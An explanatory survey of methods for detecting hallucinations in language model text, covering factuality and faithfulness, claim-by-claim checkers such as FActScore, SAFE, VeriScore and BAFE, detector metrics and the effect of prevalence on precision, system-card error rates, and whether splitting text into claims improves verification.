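# Detecting hallucinations in AI text, from short answers to long documents

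## What hallucination detection is and why length and structure matter

Hallucination detection is the search, usually automated, for statements in a language model's output that are false or unsupported by the source they should be based on. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text word by word. Its wrong statements read as fluently as its right ones, so errors are hard to notice. People now use these models to summarise documents, draft clinical notes, prepare court filings and write long research reports, and few readers will check every sentence by hand.

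Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that much of the research deals with answers of one or two sentences that contain a single claim, a statement that evidence can support or contradict. These answers are easier for a detector because each is right or wrong as a whole. A long report mixes true and false claims, often in the same paragraph, so a useful detector has to pick out the false ones.

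### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false, or that the source it should rest on does not support. The first is a failure of factuality, or agreement with the world, and the second is a failure of faithfulness, or agreement with a given source document. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each. In the first, a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell invented. In the second, a model summarizes a passage that traces the Nile to the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary says the river begins in "mountain ranges". A reader can detect the second error from the passage alone.

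A statement in a summary can be true but unfaithful to the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a news article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary mentioned "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" and the "2016" election. No such MP exists. The year is correct, but including it is unfaithful because the article does not give it. Maynez and colleagues would accept true additions that improve a summary, but a hospital might well refuse them in a discharge letter. In the paper's sample of 500 BBC articles, more than 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong, though the systems were those of 2020.

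The opposite case is an answer that is true but unfaithful to its source, which requires a mistaken source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. When a user asks where the games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris, which is correct but contradicts the document.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues limit the term to output that conflicts with the model's training data or with its input. On their view, a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics is out of date rather than hallucinating. The distinction helps people who build models, because they can fix outdated answers by supplying newer information and hallucinations by making the model more willing to abstain. It is less useful to readers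 of a finished text, who can seldom inspect the training data and are misinformed either way.

Researchers also disagree about whether answers that admit doubt count as hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces instead of admitting uncertainty. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They then re-evaluated 14 recent methods on two models. The detectors among them flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors, even though an answer that begins "I am not sure" already warns the reader.

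*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) argues that a score reflects both the detector and the benchmark (a fixed test set with known answers) used to test it. So two detectors with the same score may have solved different problems.

### Three families of detector

The first family of methods checks the text against outside evidence. A typical system splits the text into claims, which is called decomposition, and looks for evidence on each claim in a supplied document, an encyclopedia or the web. A model or program called a verifier then judges whether the evidence supports the claim. Some verifiers are small models trained to estimate entailment, which means that one text, if true, makes another true. Others are general language models prompted for the task. The share of claims that the evidence supports is the text's factual precision. Readers can inspect the evidence behind each verdict,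 but checking takes a lot of computation. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and model calls.

Comparing repeated answers requires no evidence. The user asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and looks for disagreement. A model that gives a chemist's year of birth as 1871, 1864 and 1902 is probably guessing, while one that answers 1871 every time has probably learned the date. The method works on commercial models whose internals users cannot inspect. However, a model can repeat the same mistake every time, so Belikova and Rykov call consistency only an indirect proxy for factual support. Long texts are harder to compare because two good essays on the same subject will include different facts. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for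 Long-Form Language Model Outputs* that methods designed for short answers carry over poorly to long ones. The usual remedy is to split the text into sentences or claims, score each one against the other samples, and combine the scores.

The third family of methods uses the model's internal state. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from these numbers whether the current word belongs to a hallucination. Simpler methods use the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote. Both approaches work while the text is still being generated, and a linear probe adds almost no computation. However, the user needs access to the model's internals and gets a score with no supporting evidence. Probes also need labelled examples, and detectors trained on such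 examples may generalize poorly. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that spans several writing tasks, found that detectors fine-tuned on labelled text often did well on familiar material but much worse on other material.

### How to measure a detector

For example, a text might contain seven claims, two hallucinated and five sound. A detector gives each claim a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The hallucinated claims receive 0.9 and 0.4, and the sound ones receive 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags one hallucination (0.9) and one sound claim (0.6).

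| Measure | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the hallucinated claims that the detector flags | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| False positive rate | Share of the sound claims that it flags by mistake | 1 of 5, or 20% |
| Precision | Share of its flags that are right | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of its accuracy on hallucinated claims (50%) and on sound claims (80%) | 65% |
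| AUC | Chance that a random hallucinated claim scores higher than a random sound one | 9 of 10 pairs, or 0.9 |

Balanced accuracy gives no advantage to a detector that never flags anything. Such a detector would be right about five of the seven claims, an ordinary accuracy of 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. AUC runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking, and it does not depend on the threshold. If the user lowers the threshold to 0.35, recall rises to 100% while AUC stays at 0.9. A high AUC therefore means that a good threshold may exist, but the user still has to find it. The detector's precision is also different from the text's factual precision, which here is five claims in seven.

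Precision has a property that matters a great deal for long documents: it changes with the share of hallucinations in the material, even when the detector does not change at all. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show this with 20 items. Recall is 60% and the false positive rate 40% throughout. With ten positive items (the kind the detector should flag) and ten negative ones, precision is 60%. With five positive and fifteen negative, it falls to 33%. If *p* is the share of hallucinated claims, the general rule is

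precision = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate).

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect using a detector that looked for economic announcements in financial price movements. They checked its results against official calendars. Its precision was 100% on a set of dates that were all real announcements, 91% on a set where 82% were real, and 18% on a set where about 10% were real. The average of the first two results, about 95%, would have greatly overestimated precision on the third set.

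### The arithmetic of errors and false alarms

If each claim in a text has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a text of *n* claims is free of errors with probability 0.98ⁿ. That is 98% for a single claim, 36% for 50 claims and under 2% for 200, so a model that looks reliable on short answers would almost never produce a long report without errors.

These figures are illustrative and assume that errors are independent. If errors cluster because one false premise leads to several false conclusions, more texts will have no errors, but the rest will have more errors each. In the extreme case, 2% of reports are wrong in every claim and the other 98% have no errors. Either way, at an error rate of 2% per claim, a 200-claim report averages four errors. The evidence on length as a source of errors includes studies of whether real errors cluster.

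As a second illustration, suppose a report contains 200 claims, ten of them unsupported, and the detector has 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate, which is close to what Obeso and colleagues report for their best probes on long text. The detector catches seven of the ten unsupported claims but also flags 19 of the 190 supported ones. Seven of its 26 flags are therefore correct, a precision of 27%, even though its balanced accuracy is 80%.

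A reader who checks only the 26 flagged claims finds seven errors, while checking 26 claims at random would find one or two. But the three missed errors are among the 174 unflagged claims, and finding them means checking all of those as well. For nine flags in ten to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.4%.

A single verdict on the whole document works even worse. If a system rejects any text in which it flags at least one claim, and its false positive rate is 10% per claim, a text of 50 correct claims has about a 0.5% chance of being accepted, again assuming independence. Scoring by document can also make a detector look better than it is. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of novel summaries, notes that a model may get the verdict on a summary right by finding just one of its errors.

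Detection can be harder in real collections than in the illustration. In *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two experts compared 1,161 authentic reviews of papers at a machine learning conference with the papers themselves. They found hallucinations, meaning statements that the paper did not support, in 20 of the reviews (1.7%). A detector trained on artificially planted errors caught all 20 but also raised 252 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags were right. A version of the same model had reached 96% precision on the benchmark's own test set, where the published scores imply that about half the reviews contained a planted error. Claude Opus 4.7, a general model working from a prompt, caught 17 of the 20 with three false alarms, a precision of 85%. With so few positive cases, the difference in the number caught may be chance, but the difference in false alarms is not. Precise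 detection is therefore possible when errors are rare, but it requires a false positive rate far below 10%.

Lin and colleagues also varied the length of the text being judged. GPT-5.2 judged 80% of single sentences correctly, but only 58% of whole reviews. The researchers suggest that a small error is harder to notice among the correct statements around it.

### What a structured document adds

A long document is more than a pile of short answers, and some of its errors have no counterpart in a two-sentence reply.

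Many claims in a long document depend on earlier sections. "The second group improved twice as fast" cannot be checked without knowing which group and which measure of improvement it refers to. A detector first has to rewrite the claim so that it makes sense alone, a step called decontextualization, and the rewriting can introduce errors. Errors in early sections can also cause errors in later ones. For example, if the baseline is wrong, every percentage calculated from it will be wrong, even if the arithmetic is correct.

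A table cell that reads "14.2" makes a claim only together with its row, column and unit, and a tool that splits text into sentences may skip it. The evidence can also be hard to gather. Lin and colleagues stress that checking a peer review means combining information from methods sections, tables and appendices. In one of their real cases, a reviewer asked why the authors had chosen a threshold of 0.5, when the threshold in the paper was 0.2. A detector that looks only for assertions would miss this error because it is in the premise of a question.

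Other statements combine several sources. "Rents rose faster in Lisbon than in Madrid" may rest on one report about each city. Neither report entails the comparison, so a verifier that checks one source at a time will mark it as unsupported even when the two reports together support it. False combinations are also hard to catch, because the people, places and dates can all be real while the connection between them is wrong. Obeso and colleagues observe that many factual errors are relational in this way.

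A sentence with no citation may state common knowledge, draw a conclusion from the cited sentences around it, or be made up. A faithfulness test needs a source to compare the sentence against, but an uncited sentence doesn't identify one. The detector must either infer which source the writer had in mind or test factuality instead by searching more widely.

Finally, distant parts of a document can contradict each other. In their survey, Huang and colleagues count contradictions within an output as a type of hallucination. Their example is a model that reduces 2*x* + 3 = 11 to 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3. Those lines are adjacent, but in a report, the summary may give 420 patients and the methods section 240, thirty pages apart. A detector that checks claims one by one never compares the two numbers, and checking every pair among 200 claims would take 19,900 comparisons.

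### Three kinds of length

Studies use "long" for three quantities. One is the length of the output, the text being checked. A longer output generally contains more claims, which raises the expected number of errors and false alarms.

A long source creates a separate difficulty, even when the text being checked is short. Checking a one-page summary of a novel, for example, requires finding and connecting the right passages among hundreds of pages. *Fast and Faithful* (2026), which deals with checking answers against long documents, warns that the evidence for a claim may appear anywhere in the document, and that a system that cuts the document short can silently lose it. Retrieving selected passages carries a similar risk. Several of the detectors that Lin and colleagues tested received only the parts of a paper that a keyword search had picked out, and the team suspects that gaps in this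 material hurt methods that reason in several steps.

The third quantity is the amount of evidence a checker must search when no source is supplied. A short biography of a minor scientist contains few claims, but the page that could confirm or refute them might be anywhere on the web. If the search fails, a true claim can look the same as an invented one. Obeso and colleagues used web search to help label their training data, and counted names and dates as hallucinated when there was too little information to check them.

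The three vary separately from task to task.

| Task | Output | Source | Evidence to be searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summary of an article | Short | Short | None beyond the source |
| Summary of a novel | Short or medium | Very long | None beyond the source |
| Review of a scientific paper | Medium | Long | Mostly the paper |
| Detailed factual answer from memory | Long | None | Encyclopedia or web |
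| Deep research report | Long | Many documents | The web |

The first row is still a common test. For example, *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that covers several kinds of generation, includes the instruction to summarise a document in one sentence. The last row is the hardest combination. A deep research report is a long, cited report by an AI agent that searches the web and combines what it finds. Its checker has to deal with hundreds of claims and sources of very uneven length, and the page that settles a claim may be one the agent never opened.

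## Checking biographies fact by fact

A text that mixes true and false statements is easier to judge one claim at a time. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) did this for biographies in *FActScore*. They asked a model for a biography of a named person, split the answer into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information, and compared each claim with Wikipedia. The score measures factual precision, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. Many later checkers for long answers follow the same plan but change individual steps.

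Biographies suit the method because they consist largely of specific statements and Wikipedia covers people fairly well. Min and colleagues chose 183 people, from very obscure to very famous. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit to check because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

### One sentence through FActScore

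A program first splits the biography into sentences and passes each one to a language model, which returns a list of atomic claims. For example, in a biography of the singer and actress Ylona Garcia, a model wrote that she had appeared in various TV shows, and it named three. That sentence produced eight claims. In the original study, people corrected these lists, and a second group of annotators then looked for each claim in the English Wikipedia and gave it one of three labels.

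| Atomic claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has appeared in several TV shows | Supported |
| She has appeared in *ASAP* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| There is a TV show called *ASAP* | Supported |
| She has appeared in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| There is a TV show called *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Irrelevant |
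| She has appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| There is a TV show called *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Irrelevant |

"Not supported" covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims it doesn't address. The two irrelevant claims matter only if Garcia appeared in those programmes, and the annotators had already rejected that claim.

If a text contains *n* atomic claims and the source supports *S* of them, then

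factual precision = *S* / *n*.

This sentence scores 4/8, or 50%, counting its two irrelevant claims in the denominator. The study's published averages work out only if such claims are counted. Without them, the score would be 4/6, or 67%. A model's FActScore is the average score across all its biographies, excluding people it declined to write about.

The automatic version replaces the annotators with a second model, the evaluator. The evaluator's prompt contains passages retrieved from Wikipedia, followed by a claim such as "She has appeared in *ASAP*" and the question "True or False?" The claim passes if the evaluator gives "True" a higher probability than "False". A stricter variant also hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that word is, and the claim must pass both tests.

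Min and colleagues judged these variants by how far their estimated scores were from the human scores. The best variant for each model was less than two percentage points off. But a small gap doesn't show that a variant judged individual claims correctly, because missed hallucinations and false alarms cancel out in an average. Human annotators gave ChatGPT a score of 58.3%. Tossing a coin for every claim would have given 50%, which is 8.3 points off. One real variant, a Llama model with retrieved passages, was 17.1 points off.

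ChatGPT judged individual claims better than the stricter Llama variant did, but its overall estimates were less accurate for two of the three models in the study. Most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so they did not cancel out. ChatGPT is still the better choice for finding particular hallucinations.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%, though these scores are now out of date. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became more obscure. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so checking the 6,500 texts that the team later scored automatically would have cost $26,000.

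A model can raise its factual precision by writing less, a limitation that Min and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

### SAFE and a score for long answers

In 2024, Wei and colleagues published SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which extended fact-by-fact checking beyond biographies. It came with LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. *FactAlign* (2024), a study that trained models on factuality scores, describes how the evaluation adds a request to each prompt for as many details and examples as possible.

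After splitting the answer into claims, SAFE rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, "She has appeared in *ASAP*" would become "Ylona Garcia has appeared in *ASAP*". SAFE then removes claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a language model writes a Google query and collects the results, repeats this until it has done five searches by default, and then gives a verdict. The model receives only the snippets, the few lines of text that Google shows under each result.

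SAFE also introduced a score, F1@K, that rewards both precision and the number of supported claims. Let *P* be factual precision, *S* the number of supported claims, and *K* the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Then

*R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

with a score of zero if no claim has support. Researchers call *R* factual recall. It is a different measure from a detector's recall.

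The choice of *K* can change which of two answers scores higher. For example, one answer might make 20 claims, with 19 supported, while another makes 80, with 64 supported.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 19/20 = 95% | 64/80 = 80% |
| Factual recall at *K* = 20 | 95% | 100% |
| F1@20 | 95% | 89% |
| Factual recall at *K* = 64 | 30% | 100% |
| F1@64 | 45% | 89% |

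At *K* = 64 the long answer scores much higher, although it contains 16 unsupported claims and the short answer contains only one. At *K* = 20 the short answer scores higher. The same effect appears in the 2024 results that Bang and colleagues cite. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5%. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1 at both *K* = 64 and *K* = 178, though its score fell from 95.0% to 66.4%.

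F1@K also treats all supported claims as equally useful. The biography of Mary I could reach any target number of claims with details about her childhood and still leave out how she became queen. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), a test of answers to citizens' queries, fixes this by comparing each answer with a list of expected facts. Recall is then the share of the list that the answer covers, but someone has to write the list beforehand.

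### VeriScore and the claims that evidence can settle

FActScore and SAFE both extract every claim in a text, which works better for biographies than for ordinary answers. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". It also split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to one ranking it among the best Napoleonic museums in the world. Trivial claims raise factual precision, and overlapping ones can count the same error several times.

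A fair amount of ordinary text contains nothing to check. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,907 sentences from long Chinese answers and classed 2,484 as statements of fact. The other 15% included opinions, instructions and rhetorical questions. How much there is to check depends heavily on the type of text. Song and colleagues found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies written by GPT-4, but only three per hundred sentences in its short stories.

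Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. Each describes one event or state and the details that identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is therefore a single claim, which fails if the year is wrong. The extracting model processes one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after as context, so it can replace pronouns during extraction and doesn't need SAFE's separate rewriting step. VeriScore also has no relevance filter, because Song and colleagues found that SAFE's filter removed claims worth checking. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which re-tests methods for making models more accurate, cites the same objection.

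The claim itself then serves as the Google query, and a model compares it with up to ten results. The final score is F1@K, where *K* is the median number of claims per answer across all answers to that kind of prompt.

Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons, but the setup favoured VeriScore. Raters were told to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to minimise, and SAFE ran without its relevance filter to save time and money. The result is good evidence that VeriScore produces cleaner lists, but weak evidence that it detects errors better.

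A second exercise showed that an "unsupported" verdict usually means the search found no proof either way. Annotators read the search results for 320 claims and found 176 supported, nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive. VeriScore counts the last two groups together as unsupported. Only 16 of these 144 claims (11%) conflicted with any of the search results: the nine contradicted ones, and seven inconclusive ones on which the results disagreed. An editor can correct a contradicted claim immediately but has to research an inconclusive one further.

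### Three checkers on the same 786 claims

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests FActScore and SAFE against BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation), a checker built for the paper's experiment on length. BAFE first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page, much as FActScore does. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim to stand alone, runs one Google search and checks the claim against the titles and snippets of the top five results. It flags a claim only if neither the page nor the search results support it.

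The test used 18 biographies by three models, containing 786 atomic claims in total. Three people with full internet access judged every claim. They agreed unanimously on 685, and a majority vote settled the others.

| Checker | Agreement with people | Claims judged as people did | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | 550 of 786 | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
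| SAFE | 84.5% | 664 of 786 | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | 702 of 786 | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

Many of FActScore's errors come from checking a biography only against its subject's Wikipedia page. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page confirms this, but Flaherty's page does not mention it. FActScore also leaves references unresolved, as in "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford," which nobody can check without knowing which film it means.

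SAFE solves both problems but depends on Google's search snippets. It rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page describe his stage career, but the snippets didn't describe it. Some also included Google's note that the words "career" and "plays" were missing from the page, which an evaluator can mistake for evidence against the claim.

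More searching did not always help. One biography correctly stated that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. SAFE's searches kept returning the same snippet, which gave the film's 50 nominations across all awards next to the words "Academy Awards". SAFE counted all 50 as Oscar nominations and rejected the claim. BAFE's single search returned a Wikipedia snippet with the right number.

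All these mistakes are false alarms, and the design of BAFE suggests that false alarms were FActScore's main weakness. BAFE's second level rechecks only the claims that its first level rejects, so false claims that pass the first level go uncaught. If the first level gives the same verdicts as FActScore, BAFE's net gain of 152 claims means that at least 152 of FActScore's 236 errors were sound claims wrongly rejected.

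Min and colleagues found a much smaller problem in 2023. They searched the rest of the web for 30 ChatGPT claims about obscure people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for only three. The sample was small, and little is online about obscure people. Newer models also make fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the claims missing from a Wikipedia page is likely to be true. Checking claims against Wikipedia was adequate for ChatGPT in 2023, but it may produce mostly false alarms on a better model.

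BAFE's lead over SAFE is less certain than its lead over FActScore. BAFE judged only 38 more claims correctly than SAFE across 18 biographies. Agreement is also measured as plain accuracy, which favours lenient checkers when most claims are true. Even BAFE misjudged 84 claims, between four and five per biography.

### Faster checkers

The main drawback of these methods is that they repeat model calls and searches for each sentence or claim. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that for a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore needs 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and another 23 model calls for the verdicts, which takes about 100 seconds in total.

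VeriFastScore instead runs one search per sentence, then gives the whole answer and all the search results to a small model that lists and labels the claims in a single pass. Rajendhran and colleagues trained this model on VeriScore's output. VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, and the two methods' scores correlate at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the average scores of the models being tested (1 would be perfect).

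Agreement on individual claims is much weaker. VeriFastScore gave the same label to 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different label to 18%, and missed 15%. This may be good enough to rank models, but it is a serious problem for a reader who wants to know which sentence to correct. The comparison also treats VeriScore's labels as the right answers, so copying one of its mistakes counts as a success.

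Other designs make fewer or larger checks. A method in *Embedding Trust* (2025) divides a biography into about 28 segments, compared with about 100 atomic claims in FActScore, and judges all the segments in one query. FaStFact, which *ElementCheck* (2026) uses for comparison, extracts claims from larger pieces of text and reads longer passages of evidence to avoid the problem with snippets. It also skips the search when the evaluator is already confident. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a study of machine-written summaries, describes such a step with a confidence threshold of 0.995. The risk is that the evaluator has learned the same false claim as the model that wrote the text and passes it without a search.

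*EAVer* (2026) trains a model to manage the whole checking process. The model groups related claims, searches only when it is uncertain, and keeps the evidence for later claims. For the sentence about Garcia, it could use one page about her to check several claims, while SAFE would run five searches for each. The evaluation includes a separate False Support Rate for unsupported claims that the system marks as supported, which a reader would never see flagged.

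The older methods are still in use, now with newer models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* runs FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore on GPT-5.4, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore on GPT-5. *DeepFact* (2026) applies SAFE and VeriScore to research reports, which are much harder to check than biographies. The 2025 agreement figures may understate what the same steps can achieve now, since BAFE used GPT-3.5, a Llama model and GPT-4o mini. However, a better model can't make up for facts missing from a Wikipedia page. Whether splitting the text helps a strong verifier at all is a separate question.

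### Error rates in system cards

AI companies publish system cards on the testing and safety of new models, and some include claim-level error rates. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of the reasoning version's claims were incorrect, and 9.6% of the standard version's. The rates for the earlier models o3 and GPT-4o were 12.7% and 12.9%. The chart also gives the number of correct claims per response, between 5.9 and 7.7, which shows that GPT-5's reasoning version did not achieve its low error rate by writing much less.

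In that version, 4.8% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 22.0% for o3. The 4.8% cannot be derived from the claim-level error rate of 4.5%. With about 7.5 claims per response, 29% of responses would contain an error if errors were independent. The published share is much lower because it counts only major errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster.

The rates have since fallen, but they are hard to compare over time. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 shows that 0.8% of the reasoning version's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. In the same card, the share of incorrect claims for GPT-5's reasoning version was 1.1%, about a quarter of the 4.5% in the earlier chart. Most of the apparent drop from 4.5% to 0.8% therefore comes from a change in the test or the deployed model, and only the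 drop from 1.1% to 0.8% compares the two models directly.

The grader is itself a language model with web access, so it makes errors of the kinds described above. If *p* is the true share of incorrect claims, the rate that the grader reports is

reported rate = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate.

A reported error rate of 0.8% means that the grader wrongly flagged at most about 0.8% of sound claims, far fewer than FActScore did in the 2025 comparison. But it doesn't limit how many errors the grader could have missed. If the grader raised no false alarms but caught only half the incorrect claims, the true rate would be 1.6%. A 200-claim report would then average about three errors, or more if long reports are more error-prone than the short chat answers in the test.

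OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) reported claim-level and response-level error rates on three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the rates do not measure how often ordinary users encounter errors.

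OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factuality only on conversations in which users flagged errors. It measures whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. Both measures score whole responses rather than individual claims, so a response with one wrong date counts the same as a response with ten invented facts.

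Anthropic takes a different approach in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports results on closed-book questions that the model must answer from memory or abstain from answering. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. This test measures whether a model abstains when it should, but a model can agree to write a biography with 40 claims and still guess at several of them.

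## Does splitting text into claims improve checking?

Splitting a text into claims shows a reader which part is wrong, but it does not reliably make a checker's verdicts more accurate. Published results conflict. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) suspected that this is because studies differ in the evidence they pair with each claim and in how reliable their verdicts on individual claims are.

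### Matching the evidence to each claim

The researchers collected 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, along with news articles published within two days of each event. Like model output, these human-written rumours mix true and false statements. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims using FActScore's method, and the team checked the results by hand. Three doctoral students then labelled the sub-claims true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in the articles that justified each label.

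One tweet reported that a Germanwings Airbus with 148 people on board had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf.

| Sub-claim | Marked evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A Germanwings jet has crashed | A French minister said there were no survivors | True |
| It was carrying 148 people | It carried 144 passengers and six crew | False |
| It crashed in southern France | A report places the crash in a remote part of southern France | True |
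| It was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf | A report gives the same route | True |

The tweet as a whole is labeled "true" because the exact number of people matters less than the rest of the news. Many checkers would reject the tweet, because they accept a text only if every claim in it passes.

The team then used an open model, Qwen3-14B, to judge whole rumours true or false, leaving out 125 that were still unverified. In the baseline, the model received the rumour and all its evidence. One split version listed the sub-claims and repeated all the evidence after each, while the other gave each sub-claim only its own marked sentences. The team ran both split versions with and without the students' labels. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two verdicts and averages the results. A perfect score is 1.

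| What the model received | Without human labels | With human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rumour, all evidence | 0.564 | – |
| Sub-claims, same evidence repeated | 0.581 | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | 0.549 | 0.627 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when each sub-claim has its own evidence and reliable labels. In the table, however, giving each sub-claim its own evidence without labels lowered the score from 0.581 to 0.549, below the baseline. The only clear improvement came when the prompt also revealed which sub-claims were true, which is most of what a checker is supposed to find out. With repeated evidence, even the human labels did not significantly improve F1.

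The team also tested repeated evidence, without labels, on two collections that had no hand-marked sentences. On 163 claims about COVID-19, splitting made no clear difference (0.737 before, 0.725 after). On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, a general fact-checking collection with six to ten sources per claim, the score fell from 0.755 to 0.688. Some of that loss may come from the repetition rather than the splitting, because repeating the articles makes the prompt very long and the researchers cut off anything beyond about 41,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Checkers like FActScore avoid this problem by judging each claim in a separate query.

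### Why abstaining can be safer than guessing

In ordinary use, a program has to label the sub-claims. Akhter and colleagues tried Qwen3-14B itself and a small neural network that they trained on tweets and articles. When each sub-claim had its own evidence, the final scores were 0.596 with Qwen's labels and 0.584 with the network's. With repeated evidence, they fell to 0.434 and 0.442. These runs used a smaller test set, so comparisons with the table are rough, but wrong labels clearly lowered the scores more when the evidence was repeated.

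The network was much worse than Qwen at labelling sub-claims (macro-F1 of 0.458 against 0.569), but the final verdicts were almost as good. The researchers attribute this to the network abstaining more often. It answered "unverified" for 35% of sub-claims, compared with 16% for Qwen. Suppose a labeller cannot confirm the route of the Germanwings flight. If it guesses "false", the final model receives two false sub-claims out of four and may reject the tweet. If it abstains, the final model receives two true sub-claims, one false and one unverified, and can still check the evidence itself.

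Abstaining can also leave false claims undetected. The network identified only 4% of the false sub-claims, compared with 31% for Qwen. The evidence that abstaining helps is also weak, since it rests on two labellers and the network's results varied widely between runs. Still, the argument applies to the checkers in the previous section. VeriScore, for example, groups inconclusive claims with contradicted ones, so every abstention lowers the text's score.

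### Splitting single sentences

*MiniCheck* (2024) tests a simpler case, in which the checker is given the document it needs and judges one sentence. The benchmark combines ten collections of human-judged sentences, most of them written by language models. The researchers ran each checker on whole sentences and then on the atomic claims in each sentence. In the second test, a sentence passed only if all its claims passed.

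Splitting sentences into claims barely changed GPT-4's balanced accuracy, which went from 75.3% to 75.6%. The accuracy of the paper's own small checker, MiniCheck-FT5, fell from 74.7% to 73.3%, and that of six other small checkers changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. A sentence usually contained two to four claims, so splitting multiplied the cost by about the same factor. The GPT-4 bill for the 13,000 test items rose from $107 to $212.

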